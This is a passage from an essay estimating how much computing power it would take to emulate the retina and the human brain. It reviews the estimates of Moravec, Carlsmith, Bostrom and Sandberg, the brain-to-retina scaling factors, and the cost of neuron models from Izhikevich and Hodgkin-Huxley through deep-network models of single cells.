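More recent work has mostly extended the range of animals and stimuli. A 2024 preprint, *Modeling responses of macaque and human retinal ganglion cells to natural images*, applies a convolutional network to human cells, which partly answers the objection that results from salamanders may not hold for people. Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation*, compared responses to natural scenes and to random flicker, and concluded that the primate retina adapts to the statistics of the stimulus. A program with one fixed set of filters may therefore not be enough for both. Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024), in *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks*, built adaptation into the network to capture the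 retina's responses as conditions change.

Researchers are also still discovering new things the retina does. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024) describes a type of mouse ganglion cell that responds to particular combinations of colours and seems to signal a change of visual context. The researchers found it by training a network on recordings from ganglion cells and then searching for the stimuli that excited each model cell most.

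The 2025 review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* reports that simple models with two stages of filtering have worked well for photographs flashed onto the retina, but may not be enough for natural films, for which deep networks are currently the most successful models. In *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026) model responses to films using spatial contrast, or how much the brightness varies within a cell's patch. Finding the average and variance of 49 pixels takes about 150 operations. At 100 images a second, this comes to 15,000 operations a second per cell, or 1.5 × 10^10 for the retina, not counting any filtering over time.

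If a compact model of this kind could match the deep networks on films, the computing needed to predict the cells' firing might drop to 10^11 or less. For now, the deep networks have the best record on films, and they need more computing. The new stimuli increase the computing needed because they add to what a program has to reproduce, but the additions that anyone can estimate so far look small compared with 10^13.

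### Does a program have to match the cells?

The case for the higher figures is that nobody knows which details of the ganglion cells' signals the rest of the brain uses. Chichilnisky told Carlsmith that it is hard to know when to stop refining a model, because a given inaccuracy may or may not matter. A program also has to work for untested images and reproduce the correlations between cells, some of which the networks may miss even when they predict each cell's average rate well. Chichilnisky's laboratory has recorded about 50 billion spikes from some 500,000 ganglion cells, and he says in the notes from Open Philanthropy that even this may not be enough data.

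There is also some evidence that the networks' computation isn't mostly waste. Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the units inside their network with recordings from bipolar and amacrine cells in other retinas. Many of the units behaved much like particular real cells, although the training had used only the ganglion cells' output. This suggests that a program may have to perform some of the same steps as the retina to predict its output accurately.

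But Moravec was asking what a machine needs in order to see, and a robot's later programs can use any description of the image that contains the useful information, whether or not it matches a salamander's neural code. Even an animal's brain must tolerate some error, because the same ganglion cell responds differently each time the same film is shown. The networks predict the average response over these repetitions, and they were built to predict and explain the retina rather than to do its job with the least computing.

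Moravec's 10^9 still looks too low for a machine that only has to see. Using ten routines per fibre instead of one, and 100 images a second instead of ten, would raise it to 10^11. For a program that has to send realistic signals down an optic nerve, 10^12 to 10^13 is better supported, while 10^14 depends on giving each cell its own network. Even 10^13 is only a tenth of what the V100 graphics processor can do. This fits with Meister's remark to Carlsmith that the difficulty of connecting to the nerve fibres, not computation, has held back artificial retinas.

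One way to narrow the range would be to measure how much information about the scene a program's output preserves. *Fixational eye movements enhance the precision of visual information* (2024) reconstructed images from the spikes of whole populations of primate ganglion cells, because an accurate model of the spikes doesn't directly show how well they convey what the eye is looking at. Someone could run the same kind of reconstruction on the output of a program that uses little computing and one that uses much more. If the images were equally good, the extra computing would be going into details of the firing that carry little information about the scene.

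## Can a figure for the retina be scaled to the whole brain?

Moravec scaled his retina figure to the whole brain by multiplying it by 100,000, his estimate of how many times larger the brain is. Comparing the two by a measure other than size gives a different multiplier. Carlsmith collects several such multipliers and applies each to Moravec's 10^9 instructions a second for the retina and to the 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s of the salamander and primate networks.

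| Basis of comparison | Brain ÷ retina | Brain, from 10^9 | Brain, from 10^13 | Brain, from 10^14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |

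The results range from 10^12 to 10^20. Differences among the figures for the retina account for five of these eight orders of magnitude, and the choice of multiplier accounts for the other three.

Some of the counts behind the multipliers are uncertain too. The retina has about 10^8 neurons if you count every photoreceptor, but the rods matter little in bright light, and leaving them out raises the ratio of brain neurons to retinal neurons from 10^3 towards 10^4. The ratio of synapses depends on Sarpeshkar's figure of a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith isn't sure where Sarpeshkar got it.

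### How big is a retina?

The highest and lowest scaling factors based on mass or volume come from very different estimates of the retina's size. Moravec gave its weight as 0.02 grams, which makes the brain about 75,000 times heavier, and he rounded this up to 100,000. Sarpeshkar multiplied an area of 2,500 square millimetres by an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres to get 400 cubic millimetres, or about 0.4 grams. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is only 3,750 times as large.

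We can check both figures against the size of the eye. A human eyeball is about 24 millimetres across, so its surface area is π × 24² ≈ 1,800 square millimetres. The retina lines roughly two thirds of the inside, or about 1,200 square millimetres. Sarpeshkar's area is about twice the real one, but Moravec's error is much larger. His 1998 paper describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. At that thickness, 0.02 grams of tissue would cover only 40 square millimetres, a thirtieth of the real area.

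| Thickness | Volume at 1,200 mm² | Brain ÷ retina |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.16 mm (Sarpeshkar) | 190 mm³ | 7,800 |
| 0.5 mm (Moravec) | 600 mm³ | 2,500 |

Sarpeshkar's ratio of about 4,000 falls within this range despite the oversized area, but Moravec's ratio of 100,000 is at least 12 times too high. Multiplying Moravec's retina figure of 10^9 by 4,000 instead gives 4 × 10^12 for the brain.

The smaller area also lowers one of the figures for the retina. The figure of 10^13 FLOP/s for the salamander network (9 × 10^12 before rounding) was based on 400 copies covering 2,500 square millimetres. Covering 1,200 square millimetres would take about 190 copies, which lowers the total to about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, even with twice as many ganglion cells per copy.

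Moravec's two errors work in opposite directions. His multiplier for scaling up to the whole brain was too high by a factor of about 25. If replacing the retina in a machine that only has to see takes something like 10^11 operations a second, his figure of 10^9 was too low by a factor of 100. Correcting both gives 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which is close to his original answer.

### Instructions per neuron

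Because the multiplier is too large, Moravec's estimate also works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron in the brain but only ten for each one in the retina. The comparison with edge detectors is no evidence that a brain neuron needs a hundred times as much computing as a retinal neuron.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, instead says that Moravec worked out the computing power equivalent to one neuron and multiplied it by the number of neurons in the brain. That would give 10 × 10^11 = 10^12, but Bostrom reports 10^14. He divides this by 10^11 neurons to get 1,000 operations a second, which he takes as what an efficient program might need for each neuron.

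The difference would have changed Bostrom's forecast. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^14 operations a second between 2004 and 2008. But he reports that the fastest one in December 1997 could already do 1.5 × 10^12, so under the method he describes, fast enough hardware already existed.

In his 2004 recollections, Moravec says that he scaled by neuron count to get the 10^13 figure in *Mind Children*, and switched to volume for his next book because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. But 10^13 is 10,000 times his figure for the retina, and by his usual numbers the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons. *Mind Children* also already describes the retina's neurons as smaller and more tightly packed than average, in a line Carlsmith quotes. The factor of 10,000 looks like a compromise between 1,000 for neuron count and 100,000 for volume.

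Moravec was right that brain neurons are larger, but he overestimated the difference. Dividing the brain's volume by 10^11 neurons gives each one about 15,000 cubic micrometres, including its share of glia and blood vessels. A retina of 0.02 cubic centimetres would give each neuron 200 cubic micrometres, one seventy-fifth as much. With the corrected volumes, a retinal neuron has between 2,000 and 6,000 cubic micrometres, so a brain neuron has roughly 2.5 to 8 times as much. Scaling by volume gives each brain neuron 25 to 80 instructions a second.

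### Sandberg against Moravec

The journal that published Moravec's 1998 paper also printed comments from readers. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, mostly asks whether computing power is what limits progress in AI. Anders Sandberg, who wrote the roadmap with Bostrom ten years later, objected to scaling by volume, arguing that the tissues differ in structure and in the constraints on them. He preferred to compare numbers of neurons, and estimated that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina.

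Sandberg concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his own ratios give 10^12 to 10^13, which would make it too large by that much. "Small" is therefore probably a slip. He may have been thinking of a second estimate in the same comment, which was higher than Moravec's. For that one, he grouped the cells of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links, and at 100 spikes a second along each link there are 10^16 events a second. At one instruction per event, this is a hundred times Moravec's figure.

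Moravec replied that evolution can as easily make two small neurons as one neuron twice the size, because both require the same materials and metabolism. He therefore expected brains to maximize computation per unit of volume, regardless of the number of neurons. He suggested that a neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, gives Moravec some support. It has about 69 billion neurons, 80% of the brain's total, but only about a tenth of its mass, and it uses less than a tenth of its energy. Most of these neurons are tiny granule cells with few synapses. Scaling by neuron count assigns four fifths of the brain's computing to the cerebellum, yet some people born without one have only mild impairments. The cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons, which makes it equivalent to 160 retinas by count. By mass,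 at 1,233 grams against the retina's 0.4, it is equivalent to about 3,000. The figure of 160 seems too low for the part of the brain that does most of our seeing and planning.

Moravec's argument about metabolism is in effect an argument for scaling by energy use. Sarpeshkar estimated that the retina's rods use 2.1 milliwatts in the dark, and the ratio of 4,000 in the table implies about 5 milliwatts for the whole retina if the brain uses 20 watts. A retina of 0.4 grams would then use 12.5 milliwatts per gram, compared with about 13 for the brain, so energy and mass give about the same multiplier. The two aren't independent, though, because Sarpeshkar calculated the power from the weight.

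For a retina of realistic size, the brain-to-retina ratios of mass, volume, energy use and neuron count all give a multiplier between about 1,000 and 10,000, and it makes little difference whether Sandberg or Moravec was right about neurons. Only the ratio of synapses still supports a multiplier of 100,000 or more.

### Counting synapses

The retina has a billion synapses and 10^8 neurons, or about ten synapses per neuron, while the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. If a piece of tissue's computing grows in proportion to its number of synapses, Moravec's multiplier was too low. His own example suggests that computing grows more slowly, since a neuron with 200 times as many synapses as another does only 50 times as much computing. But he chose those numbers as an illustration and had no measurements to support them.

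A count of synapses also ignores how often they are active. In an interview with Open Philanthropy, Markus Meister was open to using a scaled-up figure for the retina as an upper limit for the whole brain. He thought the right budget would be the number of synapses multiplied by the rate at which spikes arrive at them. Carlsmith estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second reach synapses in the brain. Sarpeshkar takes each of the retina's billion synapses to be active 12 times a second, which makes 1.2 × 10^10 events a second. The brain's total is then about 800 to 80,000 times the retina's. The lower part of this range agrees with the other multipliers, because most of the brain's synapses are idle at any given moment. The comparison is rough, because the rate of 12 times a second is an assumption and many retinal neurons don't spike at all.

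### Is the retina typical?

Even a perfect multiplier would help only if the retina does about as much computing for its size as the rest of the brain. Sandberg doubted this. He pointed out that the retina is highly optimised and fairly uniform, and has to be flat, which increases the distances between its cells. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network and might have much more computing power.

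Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical, and said he would have used another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. He thought his figure for the brain could be too high or too low. Because vision matters so much to survival and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, it may have evolved to pack in more computation than average tissue, which would make the figure too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't need to be transparent, so better designs may have evolved there, and the figure would then be too low.

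Bostrom argues for the first possibility on the basis of redundancy. His own count assumes 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which he rounds to 10^17 operations a second. This is a thousand times Moravec's figure, but Bostrom thinks the true value could be as low as Moravec's because many neurons seem to do the same job together. He sees no reason why the retina should be more redundant than the cortex, and if anything expects it to be less redundant, because finding edges is a basic task that evolution has had more opportunity to optimise.

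Applied to the retina, with 10^8 neurons and ten synapses each, the same count gives 5 × 10^11 operations a second. This is 500 times Moravec's 10^9, which implies a redundancy factor of 500. If the cortex is at least as redundant, emulating the brain takes at most 10^17 / 500 = 2 × 10^14 operations a second, so Bostrom's argument supports Moravec's result better than the volume ratio does. But the argument is very sensitive to the figure for the retina. If emulating the retina takes 10^11 operations a second, its redundancy is only a factor of five, and the limit for the brain rises to 2 × 10^16.

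There is some direct evidence that the cortex is redundant. Carlsmith cites a 2017 paper by Wärnberg and Kumar, which suggests that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. That is hundreds of neurons per variable, compared with about a hundred retinal cells for each fibre of the optic nerve. But animals in experiments usually do one fairly simple task, and the same neurons might vary in more ways over a whole day.

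Bostrom's argument also leaves out learning. E. J. Chichilnisky told Carlsmith that experience probably changes the brain a lot more than it changes the retina, although he thought the difference was one of degree. Connections that look redundant during one task may store what the animal needs for another. A program that keeps learning has to update its connections as well as use them. Barak Pearlmutter, whom Carlsmith also interviewed, thought it fairly reasonable to double the estimate to account for this, but neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns, and some models of learning would need more computing than that.

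Stephen Baccus thought that recurrence might be the trickiest difference between the retina and the cortex. Signals in the retina mostly travel one way, from the photoreceptors to the ganglion cells, while the cortex has many more connections and many of them form loops. A loop doesn't necessarily require more computing, since a connection that feeds back takes as much arithmetic as one that feeds forward. The recurrent network for the primate retina even reduced the computation by carrying forward a summary of past images. But loops make it harder to work out what a patch of tissue does and replace it with a short routine, because what the patch does depends on the signals it gets back from the rest of the brain. When asked whether a neuron in the cortex would take about as much computing to model as one in the retina, Baccus answered "maybe" and added that one might expect a comparison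 by volume to work.

Individual cells in the brain may also differ from those in the retina. In the large pyramidal cells of the cortex, the far end of the dendritic tree behaves differently from the cell body. Meister thought that modelling each of these cells as two simple neurons would capture this fairly well, which would double the computing needed for each one.

The case for using the retina is that a program that does the retina's whole job accounts for every mechanism that contributes to that job, known or unknown. When Paul Hughes, another commentator, complained that Moravec had ignored the microtubules inside neurons, Moravec replied that he had started from the retina as a working unit, so his figure already included whatever its microtubules do. That reply holds for the retina, but it doesn't cover mechanisms that are common in the cortex and rare or absent in the retina, which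 may include the behaviour of pyramidal cells.

### Deep Blue

Moravec's comparison with chess does not depend on the retina. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position. An ordinary computer would therefore need to execute 3.2 × 10^12 instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS, to match it. Chips built specifically for chess supplied nearly all of Deep Blue's computing power, and Moravec rated its general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS.

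To get from there to a figure for the whole brain, Moravec had to assume that Kasparov's brain played chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. His own figures suggest there is little basis for choosing that number. He puts human general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second, which makes the brain's efficiency at that task less than one part in 10^14. The brain's efficiency at chess is presumably between its efficiencies at arithmetic and at seeing, but that range allows almost any value.

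The comparison also counts every instruction that Deep Blue used, necessary or not, so it doesn't refute the lower total of 4 × 10^12 for the brain. Deep Blue had about three quarters of that total, and it seems unlikely that Kasparov used that much of his brain's capacity on chess. But he examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue and chose them better, and a more selective program could have played as well with fewer instructions.

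### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Recognising objects is a fairer test than chess, because brains evolved to do it. Carlsmith compares the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network designed to classify photographs with little computing. Its first five guesses include the right label for 95% of test pictures, which roughly matches human performance. Classifying each picture takes about 10^9 FLOP. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the network needs 10^10 FLOP/s.

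The primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, has somewhere between 0.3% and 3% of the brain's neurons. The visual cortex as a whole has perhaps 1% to 10%. The visual cortex does much more than label pictures, so Carlsmith has to guess how much of its capacity goes into work like the network's. He also has to guess how much more computing the network would need to match a person in every respect.

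| Estimate | Share of the brain's capacity | Network at human level (FLOP/s) | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10^11 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10^12 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 10^13 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The low estimate multiplies the network's computing by ten, roughly the ratio of the optic nerve's million fibres to the network's 150,000 input values. The middle estimate multiplies it by 100, because a network that copes better with unfamiliar photographs needs that much more computing. The high estimate uses a factor of 1,000, which Carlsmith says is basically arbitrary.

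The shares are just as uncertain. In one study of 307 neurons in monkey V1, what the animal was looking at explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half the cells. Among those cells it explained 28% on average, and networks trained to recognise objects could predict about half of that. Multiplying these three fractions gives 7% of the activity in V1, which Carlsmith mentions as a possible measure of the share but doesn't pursue. By that measure, the network would do the equivalent of 0.02% to 0.2% of the brain's work. With the middle estimate of 10^12 FLOP/s for the network, the whole brain would need 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

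It isn't clear that such a share means anything, though. Carlsmith compares the question to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. He still takes the comparison between the network and V1 as weak evidence that 10^17 FLOP/s isn't far too low for the brain. For the brain to need much more than that, the network would have to be doing only about a thousandth of the work of 1% of V1.

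*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms* does a second version of this check with a larger network, CoAtNet-7, which takes 2.6 × 10^12 FLOP per image. It treats the network as equivalent to all of V1, which has 280 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. At ten images a second, this gives 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The same calculation with EfficientNet-B2 would give only 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Both networks do well on standard image recognition tests, so the choice of network alone changes the estimate by a factor of 2,600.

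The write-up also explains why the comparison fails. The network's input is a still picture of 512 by 512 pixels, while the eye has about 120 million rods. The visual system also has to assemble a scene from the blurred fragments each eye movement provides, follow motion and build something like a three-dimensional model. Some of this probably happens outside V1.

Other writers have scaled up from hearing and language. Carlsmith lists two such estimates by Eric Drexler, who assumed that a speech-recognition program running at 10^9 FLOP/s does the equivalent of at least 0.1% of the brain's work, and a translation program running at 10^11 FLOP/s the equivalent of 1%. These assumptions gave him 10^12 and 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Ray Kurzweil started from a program that locates sounds and got 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't check any of these estimates. All three depend on a guess about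 how much of the brain the task uses, whereas the retina is a separate piece of tissue that researchers can measure.

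## What does it cost to represent every neuron?

Counting the brain's neurons and synapses avoids having to guess how much of the brain a task uses. One such count is the one that Bostrom compared with Moravec's estimate:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

He rounds this to 10^17 and doubts that the true value is much higher. The factor of five comes from counting each bit as one operation, although a computer can add a five-bit number in one step.

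The firing rate makes a much bigger difference. Using Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second reduces Bostrom's total by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

| Average spikes per neuron per second | Signals reaching synapses per second | Operations per second, at five per signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (Bostrom) | 5 × 10^16 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| 10 | 5 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^16 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
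| 0.1 | 5 × 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^14 |

The lower rates rest mainly on a 2003 study by Peter Lennie, who worked out how many spikes the brain's energy supply could support. He got 0.16 spikes a second for the average neuron in the cortex, and only 0.94 when he chose assumptions that all understated the energy spikes use. At an average of 13 spikes a second, the brain would use more energy than the whole body does, so the average can't be 100. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

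However, Bostrom's 100 is also the number of time steps his program takes each second. In a note to the calculation, he says that 100 signals a second corresponds to time steps of 10 milliseconds, and that steps of 1 millisecond would make the total ten times larger. (He doesn't raise the total, because he suspects that his other inputs are too high.) If the program updates each synapse 100 times a second, a lower firing rate doesn't reduce the amount of computing.

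### Paying by the spike or by the time step

A program that does one operation for each spike that reaches a synapse needs 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s at Carlsmith's firing rates. Doing one operation every millisecond for each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. At one spike a second, a synapse is idle in 999 of every 1,000 steps, so nearly all of those operations are for idle synapses.

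A program can often track the fading effects of spikes with one number per neuron, without updating every idle synapse. The argument for updating idle synapses is that the channels a spike opens in the next cell take some tens of milliseconds to close, so two spikes that arrive close together add up to more than two that arrive far apart. But if the effects of all the neuron's synapses fade at the same rate, the program can add each new spike to a running total and shrink the total by, say, 5% every millisecond. That takes one multiplication per neuron per step, or 10^14 a second for the brain. If the effects fade at four different rates, the neuron needs four totals.

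The program has to update each synapse at every time step only if it can't wait for the next spike and then calculate how the synapse has changed since the last one. Carlsmith assumes that it mostly can, and says his range would rise by a few orders of magnitude if he is wrong.

### From one operation per spike to a hundred

A spike either happens or doesn't, so the program can add the synaptic weight to the receiving cell's voltage without first multiplying the weight by the spike's size. This takes one operation, the low end of Carlsmith's budget.

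The high end is 100 operations per spike, and he chose it largely to leave room for things that the simple model omits. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, for instance, assigns at least 40 operations to the rise and fall of the current after a spike and at least 10 to learning. With 2.4 × 10^14 synapses and 5 spikes a second, this gives

2.4 × 10^14 × 5 × 50 = 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

At Carlsmith's firing rates, the same calculation would give between 10^15 and 10^16. The 40 operations also seem too many if a neuron's synapses can share a running total.

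Synapses are unreliable, too. A spike may have less than a 10% chance of releasing a given packet of transmitter at one synapse and more than a 90% chance at another. A program can imitate this by drawing a random number, which takes little computation, and most network models leave the randomness out. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed, thought it was an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in some more complicated way.

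The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows which rule the brain uses. The simplest candidates strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the recent activity on both sides of it, and take perhaps three to five operations per update. Methods like those that train artificial neural networks roughly double the computing needed to run the network. In a model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi, each synapse has several hidden variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't immediately overwrite old ones. One test of this idea added 30 variables to every synapse, but the program took only 1.5 to 2 times as long to run.

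All of these fit within 100 operations per spike. Variables that change over minutes don't need updating every millisecond. If a program did update every variable that often, 30 variables at each of 10^15 synapses would need 3 × 10^19 operations a second, which would exceed the budget. Connections grow even more slowly. In one study of adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small spines on which many synapses sit appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Konrad Kording has suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, which would be harder to fit within the budget because they outnumber synapses.

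Multiplying 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second by 1 to 100 operations per spike gives Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He acknowledges that he chose the ends of this range loosely. He started from one operation per spike, then checked how many complications an extra factor of 100 would cover.

### Deciding when to fire

A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. A neuron's voltage changes all the time, so a program normally updates it at every step, a thousand times a second or more. A neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives only 100 to 10,000 spikes a second. Updating the neuron can therefore take as much computing as adding up its inputs, even though it has thousands of synapses.

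The simplest model of a neuron comes from artificial neural networks. It adds up the inputs and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The additions are already counted under synapses, so only the comparison with zero is new. One comparison every 10 milliseconds is 100 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain.

Such a unit has no memory of when it last fired, and real neurons do. Many of them fire quickly when a stimulus begins and then slow down. Eugene Izhikevich designed a model that captures this and many other firing patterns with two equations and a reset:

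change in v per millisecond = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

change in u per millisecond = a(bv − u)

if v reaches 30, record a spike, set v to c and add d to u.

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, I is the incoming signal, and u represents the slower processes that pull the voltage back down. The constants a, b, c and d determine the type of neuron. A common setting is a = 0.02, b = 0.2, c = −65 and d = 8. With these values and no input, the neuron can rest at v = −70 and u = −14, where neither changes. The table shows how the neuron responds to a steady input of 10.

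| Millisecond | v at the start | u at the start | Change in v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −70 | −14 | +10 |
| 2 | −60 | −14 | +8 |
| 3 | −52 | −13.96 | +12.1 |
| 4 | −39.9 | −13.89 | +28.1 |
| 5 | −11.8 | −13.77 | +110.4, so it spikes |
| 6 | −65 | −5.54 | −0.5 |

The first spike comes after five milliseconds. The reset then raises u so much that it almost exactly cancels the input. The second spike comes 21 milliseconds after the first, so the neuron has slowed down although its input hasn't changed.

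Updating v takes three multiplications and five additions or subtractions. Updating u takes two of each, and checking for a spike takes one comparison. That makes 13 operations per millisecond, which matches Izhikevich's figure in *Which model to use for cortical spiking neurons?* (2004). The model therefore needs about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron and 10^15 for the brain. A one-millisecond step is crude near the top of a spike, where v jumps by more than 100. Splitting the update of v into two half-steps raises the count to 23, which doesn't change the order of magnitude.

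The next model up, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, describes the channels that produce the spike. It treats the whole cell as a single compartment with one voltage, and calculates separate currents for sodium, potassium and a general leak. The sodium current, for example, is

sodium current = maximum conductance × m³ × h × (voltage − sodium's resting voltage).

The Hodgkin–Huxley model treats each sodium channel as having three gates of type m and one of type h, all of which must be open for current to flow. Each potassium channel has four gates of type n. The share of open gates of each type changes at a rate that depends on the voltage, and calculating these rates takes six exponentials per step. If an exponential takes ten operations, the six account for half of the 120 operations that Izhikevich counts per step. Each step can be only a tenth of a millisecond long,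 so the model needs 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron and about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

| Model | Operations per step | Step | Per neuron (FLOP/s) | 10^11 neurons (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thresholded sum | 1 | 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 10^4 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^6 | 10^17 |

Carlsmith uses the first and last rows as his limits for firing decisions, which gives the same range as his budget for synapses. Both limits could be lower if a program doesn't need to update every neuron at every step. Paul Christiano suggested that the program could collect a neuron's inputs over several steps and then calculate in one go when the neuron would have fired.

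### How well do simple models predict real neurons?

Carlsmith thinks a Hodgkin-Huxley model for every neuron is probably overkill, and his impression is that many computational neuroscientists would agree. Izhikevich claims that his two equations are equivalent, after a change of variables, to a class of Hodgkin-Huxley-type models. In a 2005 test by Romain Brette and Wulfram Gerstner, another simple model predicted 96% of a detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds.

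Real neurons are harder to predict. For pyramidal cells in a dish, a 2012 review reports that simple models correctly predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes. Experimenters in such tests usually inject current into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites and any processing they do. Dong Song and colleagues avoided this problem in 2007 by recording from living rats during a memory task. Their model used the spikes entering one part of the hippocampus to predict the spikes leaving it, with about 95% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret, because a model that always predicted silence would also be right most of the time for a cell that rarely fires.

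Nobody knows how accurate a model has to be, either. If the brain uses only firing rates, a model doesn't have to time individual spikes exactly. Some circuits clearly use exact timing. Neurons in an owl's hearing system, for example, respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Most of the brain must tolerate some variation, though, because its neurons, like the retina's, don't repeat their spikes exactly.

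### Dendrites

All three models treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. Real dendrites also contain channels that can produce local spikes, so several inputs arriving together on one branch can have a larger effect than the same inputs spread over several branches. Jason Moore and colleagues (2017) found that the dendrites of some neurons in freely moving rats spiked five to ten times as often as the cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so these dendritic spikes probably do something useful.

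Adding dendrites needn't require much more computing. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like function, which takes ten operations, the total is 1,010 operations. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own function, and the cell body combines the results in the same way, the total is 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 operations, or 11% more. Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith on the project, suggested that a branching tree limits the extra computing in general, because it can't have more branches than inputs. Even with a separate function for every input, the neuron would need only about twelve times as much computing as it would with a single function.

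That argument assumes that the program already does an addition for every synapse at every step. If it does one only when a spike arrives, 1,000 synapses each firing once a second need only one addition per millisecond on average. A hundred branches, at ten operations each, would then add 1,000 operations per millisecond, or 10^6 FLOP/s. So a neuron with a hundred active branches needs about as much computing as a Hodgkin-Huxley model, and a brain full of them needs 10^17 FLOP/s. The program could avoid most of this by recalculating only the branches that have just received a spike, provided that the signals in the others fade predictably.

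Many of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected a handful of branches to be enough. In a 2003 study by Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues, a model with one layer of branches explained 94% of the variation in the response of a detailed simulated pyramidal cell, compared with 82% for a model without branches. Eric Jonas was less sure. He thought active dendrites could conceivably require from ten to 100,000 times as much computing as a simple sum.

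### A deep network for one neuron

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020). They started with a detailed model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond from the inputs to its synapses. They got a good match only with a network of seven layers, each with 128 channels. Carlsmith works out the cost of each millisecond as follows:

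first layer: 1,278 synapses × 35 time steps × 128 channels = 5.7 million multiplications

other six layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million multiplications

If each multiplication comes with an addition and the network runs 1,000 steps a second, it requires about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Running one such network for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

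Most of the complexity seems to come from NMDA receptors, whose channels stay open for a long time and respond to the local voltage. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the effect of these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate the cell. If this layer also took input from the last 35 steps, it would still do 5.7 million multiplications per millisecond, because nearly all of the savings come from dropping the later layers. But its inputs are spikes, and most of them are zero. If each synapse fires once a second and the program skips the zeros, the layer needs only about 6 × 10^6 additions a second. The deep network gains much less from skipping zeros, since its other six layers still need 7 × 10^9 FLOP/s. By this count, imitating the cell takes about a thousand times as much computing with the NMDA receptors as without them.

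Beniaguev and colleagues say that a smaller network might do the same job, and a later model supports this. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues based their model on how a cortical neuron works. Each synapse leaves a trace that fades with time, a small network combines the traces, and the result updates a set of memory values that fade at different rates. These values store the effects of past inputs, so the model doesn't need to reprocess a window of earlier inputs at each step. It reproduced the behaviour of the detailed cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters.

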